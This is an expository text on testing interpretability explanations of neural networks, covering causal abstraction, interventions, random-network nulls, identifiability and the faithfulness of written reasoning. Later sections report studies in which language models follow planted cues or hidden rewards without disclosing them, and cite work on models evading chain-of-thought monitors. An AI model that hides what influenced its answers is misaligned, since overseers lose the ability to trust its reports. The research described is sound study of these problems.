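One reply is to require the map to work on cases unlike its training data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it depends on knowing every input and the whole network in advance. When they trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names, IIA was low. The same kind of map had passed tests on new sentences that used the training names, so a held-out test set is not enough if it closely resembles the training set.

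In a broader response, Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an old argument in the philosophy of mind, made famous by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation if the definition is loose enough. They accept the theorem and keep a minimal definition of "implementing" an algorithm under which it holds. Even a contrived map that meets this definition provides real control, because an experimenter can use it to find edits that will make the network behave as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. People who explain a system usually want to know what it will do in cases they have not yet observed, and an arbitrary map does not help them predict this.

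Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the child should be able to do the same with arrows, provided that the child can tell up from down. If the child can't, the original explanation was too general. To support this approach, they cite a study of language models by Huang and colleagues (2025). An earlier study had located the variables that a model uses to decide whether a price lies between two numbers. Using only linear maps, Huang and colleagues found that such variables helped to predict when models would answer correctly on new versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

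This reply preserves causal abstraction by relying less on IIA. A high IIA with an unrestricted map can no longer show that an explanation is correct, so much of the evidence has to come from predicting new behaviour.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which compute weighted sums of activations, as the rotation above does. Each layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums, so it can easily use information that a linear map extracts, but it may have no way to use information that only a ten-layer map can extract. The experiments on Pythia also give the restriction some support. As the largest model learned the task, IIA with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

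Researchers disagree about how often networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case where a large pretrained language model had been shown to use a variable in non-linear form, but they acknowledge clear cases in small networks. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A search limited to linear maps may miss a variable stored non-linearly, but a search that allows any map may find variables that the model does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no general solution. They note that the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

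### False results from linear maps

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching along a single direction can mislead when the patch acts through a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but that ordinary inputs do not activate.

We can reproduce the problem in the small loan network from the first section, where units A and B both copy the input for a missed payment but B has no effect on the decision. We add a unit D, which is 0 for every real applicant, and have the network refuse a loan if A + *p* + 2D is at least 1, where *p* is 1 for low pay and 0 otherwise. The base applicant has adequate pay and no missed payment, so A, B, *p* and D are all 0 and the network approves the loan. The source applicant has a missed payment, so A and B are 1, while D is still 0.

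Next, we leave A alone and patch along the direction that gives B and D equal weight. B differs by 1 between the applicants and D doesn't differ at all. The patch splits this difference evenly, setting both units to 0.5. Since 2D is now 1, the network refuses the loan. B is not connected to the decision and D never varies among real applicants, so the patch used the information in B to activate a pathway that is otherwise inactive. An experimenter might wrongly conclude from the refusal that this direction holds the network's record of the missed payment.

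Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions because they rely on changes in the activations that later layers ignore (the network's null space). Wu and colleagues replied that this alone does not make an explanation false, because a network's real representation of a variable may lie partly in the null space. The loan network supports their point. If we patch along the direction that gives A and B equal weight, both units change from 0 to 1 and the network refuses the loan. The change in B does not affect the output, but the patch has put both units in exactly the state that a missed payment produces. The patch through D is misleading because D takes a value it never has for a real applicant.

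This suggests checking whether the patched activations resemble any that the network reaches on its own. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false result that can pass this check. It involves a copy of an ordinary English language model with one extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that combines this direction with the extra unit can make a swap from "man" to "woman" change the verb from "is" to "are". The model would then meet causal abstraction's standard for following the rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. The patched state need not look unusual, because the direction for verb number, unlike unit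 D, is active in ordinary sentences.

They call this combination a parasite feature and prove that it can arise whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. The proof covers all reversible linear maps and, under stricter conditions, rotations. They also found the gender rule in a real model, Pythia-1b, without adding a unit. Rotations alone had some effect, which became much stronger when the map could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. Limiting the map to linear functions therefore excludes the lookup tables in the 2025 proof but not every false explanation.

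### Networks with known mechanisms and shared benchmarks

The surest way to check a test is to try it on a network whose mechanism we already know. A single failure, such as the copy with the extra unit, is enough to prove that high IIA does not guarantee a correct explanation. It is harder to generalise from a success. For example, a method that looks only for sets of units would find the variables in the hand-built network for comparing pairs but miss them in the trained networks, where they appeared only after a rotation.

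For InterpBench (2024), Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers so that interchange interventions have the effects a chosen algorithm predicts and components outside the intended circuit do not affect the output. Researchers can then compare the circuit a method finds with the intended one. Because their weights come from training, these networks are more like ordinary models than hand-built ones are. But training on a task alone does not force a model to use a single algorithm or prevent its other components from affecting the output, so a method that relies on these properties may do worse on a large language model.

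The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) instead compares methods on shared tasks in existing language models. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of these models, so the benchmark has to score methods by the effects of interventions, which leaves it open to the same errors as IIA.

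The benchmark's two-digit addition task shows the danger. A person carries a one when the last digits add up to more than 9, and the benchmark's proposed algorithm does the same. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Rotations could not locate the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that gets more than 99 per cent of such sums right. Sutter, Yao and colleagues located it with their slightly more flexible maps, which would count as an improvement by intervention accuracy alone.

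They then removed the two dimensions that the best map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. They also found that maps of the same kind could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do. They acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the missing dimensions or may still represent the carry in a non-linear form. But the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on these two dimensions to add, even though editing them controls its answer.

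## Ruling out chance findings and rival explanations

Passing a test supports an explanation only if the explanation would probably have failed had it been false. Suppose a probe identifies positive film reviews from a network's activations with 75 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If a probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, also reaches 75 per cent, the score is no evidence that the network has learned to represent sentiment. Interchange interventions with flexible alignment maps have the same weakness, as the previous section showed.

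If two incompatible explanations of the same network pass a test equally well, the result gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues applied this reasoning to heat maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the heat map after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as its weights become random. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

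Plain gradients measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Maps made from them changed when the upper layers were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a simple edge detector, which uses no classifier, draws similar pictures.

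Later work showed that the check is harder to interpret than it first seemed. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original results reflected the images and tasks more than the methods. For instance, if a picture contains one object on an empty background, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the object. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps easily do well on the check. They also found that a correct map might change only partly while only the upper layers are random, because the lower layers still produce the same activations, and the largest of these tend to keep a strong influence on the output. Little change in a map is still a warning sign, but a map may depend on the weights, and so change a lot, without describing what they do.

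### Random networks as a comparison

A method can find an effect where none exists, as a famous neuroscience study showed. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found points in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many points without correcting for their number, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any explanation that a method returns for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

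Correcting for the number of tests would have fixed the salmon study, but it is not enough for neural networks, because even a random network's activations carry information about its input. Different words produce different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise "dreadful" even after several random layers. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features about as easy to label as those from trained transformers. A feature that is active on legal vocabulary may therefore reflect the text more than anything the network has learned.

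*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that compares the trained network with computational nulls, which are systems built to lack the mechanism. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Build *B* null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each null network, including the training of a new probe, and compute the same score.
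4. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of nulls that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

If the trained network beats 20 nulls, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If it beats 100, *p* is about 0.0099.

The paper tests three kinds of probe against 100 random networks. In the first experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. A comparison with guessing alone would therefore have suggested success at every layer. The result does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers.

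Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, gave a more mixed result. Only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers do contain the information, but much of it is already present in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at the network's input. For example, "the" is always an article, so a probe can identify it from its embedding alone. Training therefore added only the difference between the probe's scores on the trained and random networks.

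The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The nulls kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and were about 25 standard deviations above them by the end. That is strong evidence of a difference but not of a large one, because random networks of the same design can score so alike that even a small gap is many standard deviations wide.

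The paper overstates its case in saying that with fully randomised weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". When there is no real effect, a test with a threshold of 0.05 still gives a false finding up to one time in 20. BERT has 12 layers, and a researcher who tests them all and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests needs *p* to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. That requires at least 239 nulls, so a layer that beat all 100 nulls would still not pass.

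The choice of null also determines which rival explanation the test can rule out. Random weights test whether the architecture and input alone could produce the score. A partly trained copy of the network shows whether the score was already high before the network could do the task. Shuffled labels show whether the probe could have learned to predict any labels, even arbitrary ones. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which helps test the claim that particular units are special but is useless for a linear probe, whose accuracy stays the same after a rotation. Beating one of these nulls doesn't rule out the rival explanations that the others test, and even a network that beats them all may work differently from how the explanation describes.

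### When the evidence fits several explanations

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers often treat four different problems as one general fragility:

- **Estimation error** means that another sample, random seed or setting would have given a different result.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, as when an attribution has to describe an OR.
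- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim** means that the researcher measured one thing and claimed another, for instance by treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses what the probe detects.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and nulls expose many of the mismatches. The paper calls non-identifiability the deepest problem and traces it to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and attributions, because many predictive models can fit the same data. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that a classifier's output stayed the same while the heat map changed almost arbitrarily. The paper proposes restricting the kinds of explanation allowed. Overdetermination mainly affects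 causal methods, and the remedy is to try more varied interventions.

To make this precise, the paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone wants to know how the network would behave. Anyone who looks for an explanation has to make three choices: a distribution μ of queries that it should answer, a set ℰ of admissible explanations, and a measure *D* of how far two answers differ. The error of an explanation *e* is then

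*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*), with *q* drawn from μ.

For a linear probe, the queries concern ordinary inputs, the admissible explanations are linear functions of the activations, and *D* is the classification error. For interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the queries are swaps between inputs, the admissible explanations are ways of matching an algorithm to the network, and *D* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so IIA is 1 − *L*. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of ℰ has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

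The paper illustrates this with a tiny network in which units A and B both copy an input *X*, and the output is A OR B. Either unit is enough, like either record of a missed payment in the earlier loan score. There are four possible circuits, and using one means setting every unit outside it to 0. The table compares their outputs with the network's:

| | Ordinary input *X* | *X* = 0, A set to 1 | *X* = 0, B set to 1 |
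|---|---|---|---|
| The network | *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | *X* | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | *X* | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. A researcher with only that evidence should report all three, but a search program would typically return only one. Setting the units by hand eliminates every circuit except the one with both A and B. In general, if at least one explanation answers every query correctly, adding queries can shorten the list of perfect explanations but never lengthen it. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

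### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers can list every possible explanation of a very small network, but not of a large one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this for networks that compute logic gates in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use.

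The circuit-first search ran every possible part of the network, or circuit, as if it were a complete network, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for interpretations of each circuit that treated its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and were consistent with the units' activations. They found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

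The algorithm-first search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for sets of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 per cent. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. In another network of the same size, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length. Four of these fitted, in 12 placements.

The totals overstate how much some of these explanations disagree. One of the four formulas computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", and requires both to be true. Another computes "neither is 1" and "both are 1", and requires both to be false. Méloux and colleagues list placements of these two formulas in the same two units, so the formulas differ only in which state of each unit counts as "true". Labels can also differ when a unit has more than two levels of activation. For example, a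 unit that adds two inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It looks like OR if values of 1 and above count as "true", and like AND if only 2 does, but both labels partially describe the same sum. Explanations that place the same step in different units are harder to reconcile, because they imply different results from editing those units.

The researchers repeated the searches on networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing, and they undercount the interpretations because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement.

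Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Training it to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. None of these changes came close to leaving a single explanation.

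These experiments establish that, for a network of any size, a perfect circuit score or a perfect IIA does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits. The counts of explanations do not carry over to language models, which have far more units than these networks. More units suggest more explanations, but a language model also has to do many tasks with the same units, which suggests fewer explanations for each task. Experiments on networks with a dozen units cannot show which effect is stronger.

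Méloux and colleagues give one larger example, a network with two layers of 128 units that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The argument is sound, but they designed the network to end in layers of only three units and searched only that part. The example shows that a larger network can have the problem, but not how common the problem is in networks that weren't designed for the purpose.

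### Putting error bars on a causal score

A causal score also depends on which cases the researcher happened to test. A network that matches an algorithm on 93 per cent of 2,000 swaps might well have matched it on 92 or 94 per cent of another 2,000. Ordinary confidence intervals measure this uncertainty if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Many researchers instead stop testing when the score looks good enough, which makes those intervals too narrow.

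Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. The quantity to estimate is

θ = average of *Y*(*X*, *I*), with inputs *X* drawn from 𝒟 and interventions *I* drawn from Π,

where *Y* is a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the network's output matched the prediction. The researcher has to declare both 𝒟 and Π.

If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, the measured average is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 1.9 percentage points. To allow for repeated looks at the results, Asiaee divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible stopping points. Test number *n* gets 6δ/(π²*n*²) instead of δ, and these shares add up to δ. The margin after 5,000 tests widens to 4.6 points, but there is now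 a 95 per cent chance that the interval contains the true average at every stage of the experiment.

A method based on betting usually gives a narrower margin. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets on the results at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. The gambler is unlikely ever to reach £20 at fair odds, so if they do, we can reject the value at the 95 per cent level. The method works best when the scores vary little. On GPT-2 Small, it reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from about 7 percentage points to about 0.5.

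Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. The intervals remain valid if the researcher keeps drawing a fixed share of interventions from Π, chooses how to draw each one before seeing its result, and gives less weight to the kinds of intervention the search favours. In Asiaee's experiments, using past failures to guide the search helped to show that a score was low, but confirming a high score took longer than with ordinary random sampling.

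The guarantee assumes that the inputs are independent draws from 𝒟. If 𝒟 consists of sentences built from a few templates, the guarantee covers only sentences of that kind. A researcher who found a circuit by searching a set of prompts needs new prompts to certify it. The score must have upper and lower limits, so Asiaee counts a patch that restores more than 100 per cent of the original behaviour as 100 per cent, and one that makes things worse as 0. A patch that restores everything on half the prompts and does as much damage on the other half would therefore average 50 per cent instead of 0. Each interval covers one explanation chosen in advance, so someone who tests ten circuits and reports the best has to correct for all ten.

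The choice of Π can matter much more than the margin of error. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping the 256 units, out of 512 in one layer, whose activations varied most. When each of these units had a 10 per cent chance of having its activation replaced with its value on another image, the simplified network agreed with the original on 99 per cent of tests, and the betting method needed only 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. When the chance was 50 per cent, agreement fell to 69 per cent. The explanation was the same in both cases, so a certified score means little unless the report states how severe the interventions were.

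Certification also does not show which of several rival explanations is correct. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested five circuits for completing a sentence with the right name, ranging from 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. All five restored between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the original behaviour on average, and the betting method certified each at 90 per cent or more within 120 tests. More tests would give a more precise estimate of how much each circuit restores, but would not identify which one the model relies on. Asiaee accepts this limit and describes the method as a solution to estimation, not identification.

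### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want researchers to judge explanations of neural networks the same way. They mention two published accounts of how networks solve the same algorithmic task. Both accounts appear valid, but they propose inconsistent mechanisms.

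In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scheme, an explanation can be compared with others only if it is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, makes testable predictions, and describes a continuous chain of causes. They compare the explanations that qualify on "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they take from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

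Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data, and precision is how narrowly it limits what we should expect to see. An explanation has co-explanatory power if it accounts for observations together better than it accounts for each one alone:

co-explanation = log [ *P*(all the data | *E*) / product of *P*(each observation | *E*) ].

Suppose units A and B each equal 1 with probability 1/2, and we observe that both equal 1. If they copy the same input, this observation has probability 1/2. The product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, so the explanation that they copy the same input has a co-explanation of log((1/2)/(1/4)) = log 2. The explanation that the units are independent has a co-explanation of 0.

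The virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that its author did not have. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit to it reduces log(accuracy) − complexity, so that nobody can rescue it from awkward results with a few cheap additions. They also value explanations that appeal to general laws. They used a rubric to grade four methods on how well each takes account of the virtues:

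| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Testable, and adjustable for simplicity | Gives no causal mechanism |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable, and checked on new data | Easy to vary, because researchers can add features without clear justification and some features barely affect the output |
| Circuits | Testable and causal | Explain each task separately and rarely appeal to general laws |
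| Compact proofs | Reward both accuracy and simplicity | Nobody yet knows how to apply them to much larger models |

A compact proof uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy on a task. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher bound. Gaps in the explanation are harder to hide because a proof can't skip the steps that the explanation leaves out. The grades are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, and they apply to methods, so a circuit can still explain a particular behaviour better than a set of features or a proof.

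It is also unclear how far virtues such as simplicity can settle the choice between explanations. Simplicity can be measured by the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller circuits still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

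The network that computes A OR B shows why such preferences can fail. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally small and fit ordinary inputs equally well. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* correctly concludes that no preference that treats the units alike can choose between the two circuits. This includes preferences for simplicity, elegance or any other property that does not depend on the units' names.

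The paper also claims that no such preference can select a unique explanation, which is wrong. A preference for including every pathway that works would treat A and B alike and select the circuit that contains both. That circuit is also the only one consistent with the intervention results. Choosing the smallest circuit would have guaranteed a wrong answer here, which casts doubt on simplicity as a reliable sign of truth in networks with duplicated parts.

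One existing standard for circuits already gives the right answer in this example. It requires a circuit to be complete: if we remove any of the circuit's units from both the circuit and the network, the two should still behave alike. The circuit that contains only A fails this test, because removing A makes its output always 0, while the network still copies the input through B. The circuit with both units passes. It also meets the standard's requirement that every unit be needed, because each unit matters once the other is gone. The standard works because it requires extra interventions, which supports the paper's advice to test the network further when explanations are tied.

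### Whether there is one true explanation

A realist about mechanisms holds that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. A pragmatist judges an explanation by what people can predict or control with it, and can accept several at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view and denies that a network has a single correct explanation independent of anyone's purpose. But it holds that the best explanation can be determined objectively once a researcher has fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error. A researcher could still choose queries that favour a particular explanation, so the paper asks researchers to make their choice public.

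The paper argues that realists must also care about identifiability, because they cannot claim to have found the true algorithm if several fit the evidence. Pragmatists also need null comparisons, because an explanation can seem useful on a benchmark even when an explanation from a random network would have done just as well.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique explanation. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, use different basic quantities but predict the same results. The comparison fits the two XOR formulas that differ only in what they call "true", because no experiment on the network could favour one over the other. It doesn't fit the circuits for A OR B, which give different predictions for what happens when someone sets a unit by hand. An engineer can use the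 circuit with A alone to predict the network's ordinary outputs, but disabling A to switch the behaviour off will leave the output unchanged.

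## Testing explanations written in words

An explanation in prose can claim anything about a model, whereas a heat map can only score pixels and a rationale can only name parts of the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that written explanations are not confined to the input text and are more plausible to human readers. Prose is also the form in which an explanation can most easily be plausible but wrong. Language models learn to write by predicting text that people have written, and developers then train them to give answers that people rate highly. This training rewards convincing reasons without checking them against the computation that produced the answer.

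A sentence can also be ambiguous, as the bank's "because of a missed payment" was. If a model writes "I chose B because the patient has a fever", the sentence may be a claim about the model, or it may mean only that a fever is a good medical reason for B.

### Planting a cue

The best-known way to test a model's explanation of its own answer is to add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. In one 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models often chose (A) for the next question even when it was wrong, and justified it with reasoning that did not mention the pattern.

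In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how often the reasoning for these questions mentions that the model used the cue.

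If the cue changes the answers to 80 out of 200 questions, and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of those cases, the rate is 20/80, or 25 per cent. The other 120 questions don't count, because an explanation needn't mention a cue that the model didn't use. A model's output is partly random, so some answers would have changed anyway, and Chen and colleagues adjust for this.

The experiment used six kinds of cue, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

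*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar omission by Claude Opus 4.6. When asked for a random odd number, the model always gave one until the prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The whole reply in the paper's example is "42", so the test showed that the model left out an influence on its answer, but not that it gave a false reason. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

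An explanation that leaves out a cue that affected the answer is incomplete, but what it states may still be true. Suppose a model chooses B only when given both a hint and a fact about the patient. An explanation that cites only the fact omits part of the cause, but the fact did contribute. The test would refute the explanation only if the explanation stated that the fact alone determined the answer.

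A model may also mention a hint simply because it is in the prompt, so a mention does not prove that the hint influenced the answer. A tester can check for this by counting how often the model credits the hint when its answer would have been the same without it. The disclosure rate also covers only the hints that someone thought to plant, so a model could disclose all of them and still not mention that an applicant's surname influenced its answer.

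### Editing the reasoning

Another test checks whether the written steps affect the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it before letting the models answer. The answers often stayed the same, though how often varied by task.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. We change 68 to 78, delete the last step and let the model continue. If it answers 418, it has used the number in the text. If it answers 408, it may have worked out the product before writing anything, or it may have relied on the steps in the original run and corrected our mistake in the edited one. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the original steps. The edited text may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model would write.

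If editing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the reasoning affects the answer, but it may still misdescribe the cause. Suppose a model that screens job applications writes "her experience is too limited" and rejects the applicant. When a tester changes the sentence to "her experience is ample", the model accepts her, so the sentence affects the decision. But if the model would have written "ample" about the same application under another surname, the surname led to the rejection. To discover this, the tester has to change the surname and let the model write its reasoning again from the beginning.

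### Does written reasoning count as an explanation?

Some researchers think that written reasoning should not count as an explanation. Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), because training rewards a correct answer, which a model can reach without following the steps it writes down. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the steps describe how the model reached it.

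*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that is part of the computation. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything about it. But a long calculation may be too much for the network to do internally, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A reader can then see information that the answer depends on.

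The psychologists Ericsson and Simon, whom Šekrst and Geld cite, drew a related distinction between people's reports of what they attend to during a task and their explanations of why they did something, which require further inference. In 2011, Fox and colleagues reviewed 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, but having to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance.

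The argument from necessity supports claims about how a model used its written steps, such as "it wrote 68 and then added it to 340". It gives much weaker support to a claim such as "the model rejected her because of her experience", because a model might need to write several paragraphs to reach a decision and still have based its reasoning on her surname. Even when written reasoning helps produce an answer, we still need to explain why the model wrote that reasoning.

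### Descriptions of internal features

Researchers also use prose to describe the parts of a network. A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to describe, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system that writes and scores these descriptions.

A common way to score a description is to test how well it predicts when the feature is active. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for single neurons. One language model reads passages on which a neuron is highly active and writes a description, such as "text about contracts". Another model receives only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations.

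This is evidence of association, the lowest level of Pearl's ladder. Šekrst and Geld point out, as the OpenAI researchers did themselves, that the score cannot distinguish a description of what a feature responds to from a description of something that usually accompanies it. Suppose a feature is active only when a sentence contains the word "shall":

| Test sentence | Feature | Prediction from "contracts" | Prediction from "the word 'shall'" |
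|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that uses "shall" | active | active | active |
| Restaurant review | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Hymn that uses "shall" | active | inactive | active |
| Contract in plain English | inactive | active | inactive |

If the test includes only ordinary contracts and restaurant reviews, both descriptions get a perfect score. Adding hymns and plain-English contracts shows that "contracts" is wrong. The test also needs sentences that don't activate the feature, because otherwise a description as vague as "English text" would seem to fit.

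As with a probe, even a perfect score doesn't show that the network uses the feature, and features can be easy to label even in networks with random weights. To find out what a feature does, a researcher has to change it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes a score based on the effects of intervening on a feature. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) names a component by what it writes and which other components read it. One of its tests multiplies the component's activation and checks whether this affects the tokens that the name predicts. In a comparison of edited components, 97 per cent of edits affected the tokens covered by the component's own name more than those covered by another's. This is causal evidence about a component's output, but a name based on what the component writes should do well on such a test, and it could still be wrong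 about what activates the component.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a separate step to name features, because it writes a description of an activation vector directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the language model under study:

- **The verbaliser** receives the activations from one layer at one token, inserted where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about them.
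- **The reconstructor** reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the original activations.

They train the two copies together to reduce the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no more useful than guessing the mean. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

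This objective does not require the text to be readable, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had given Claude passages of text and asked it to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its initial style. The verbaliser's descriptions may sound like reports of a model's thoughts partly because Claude wrote the first examples that way.

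### Identifying a state without explaining it

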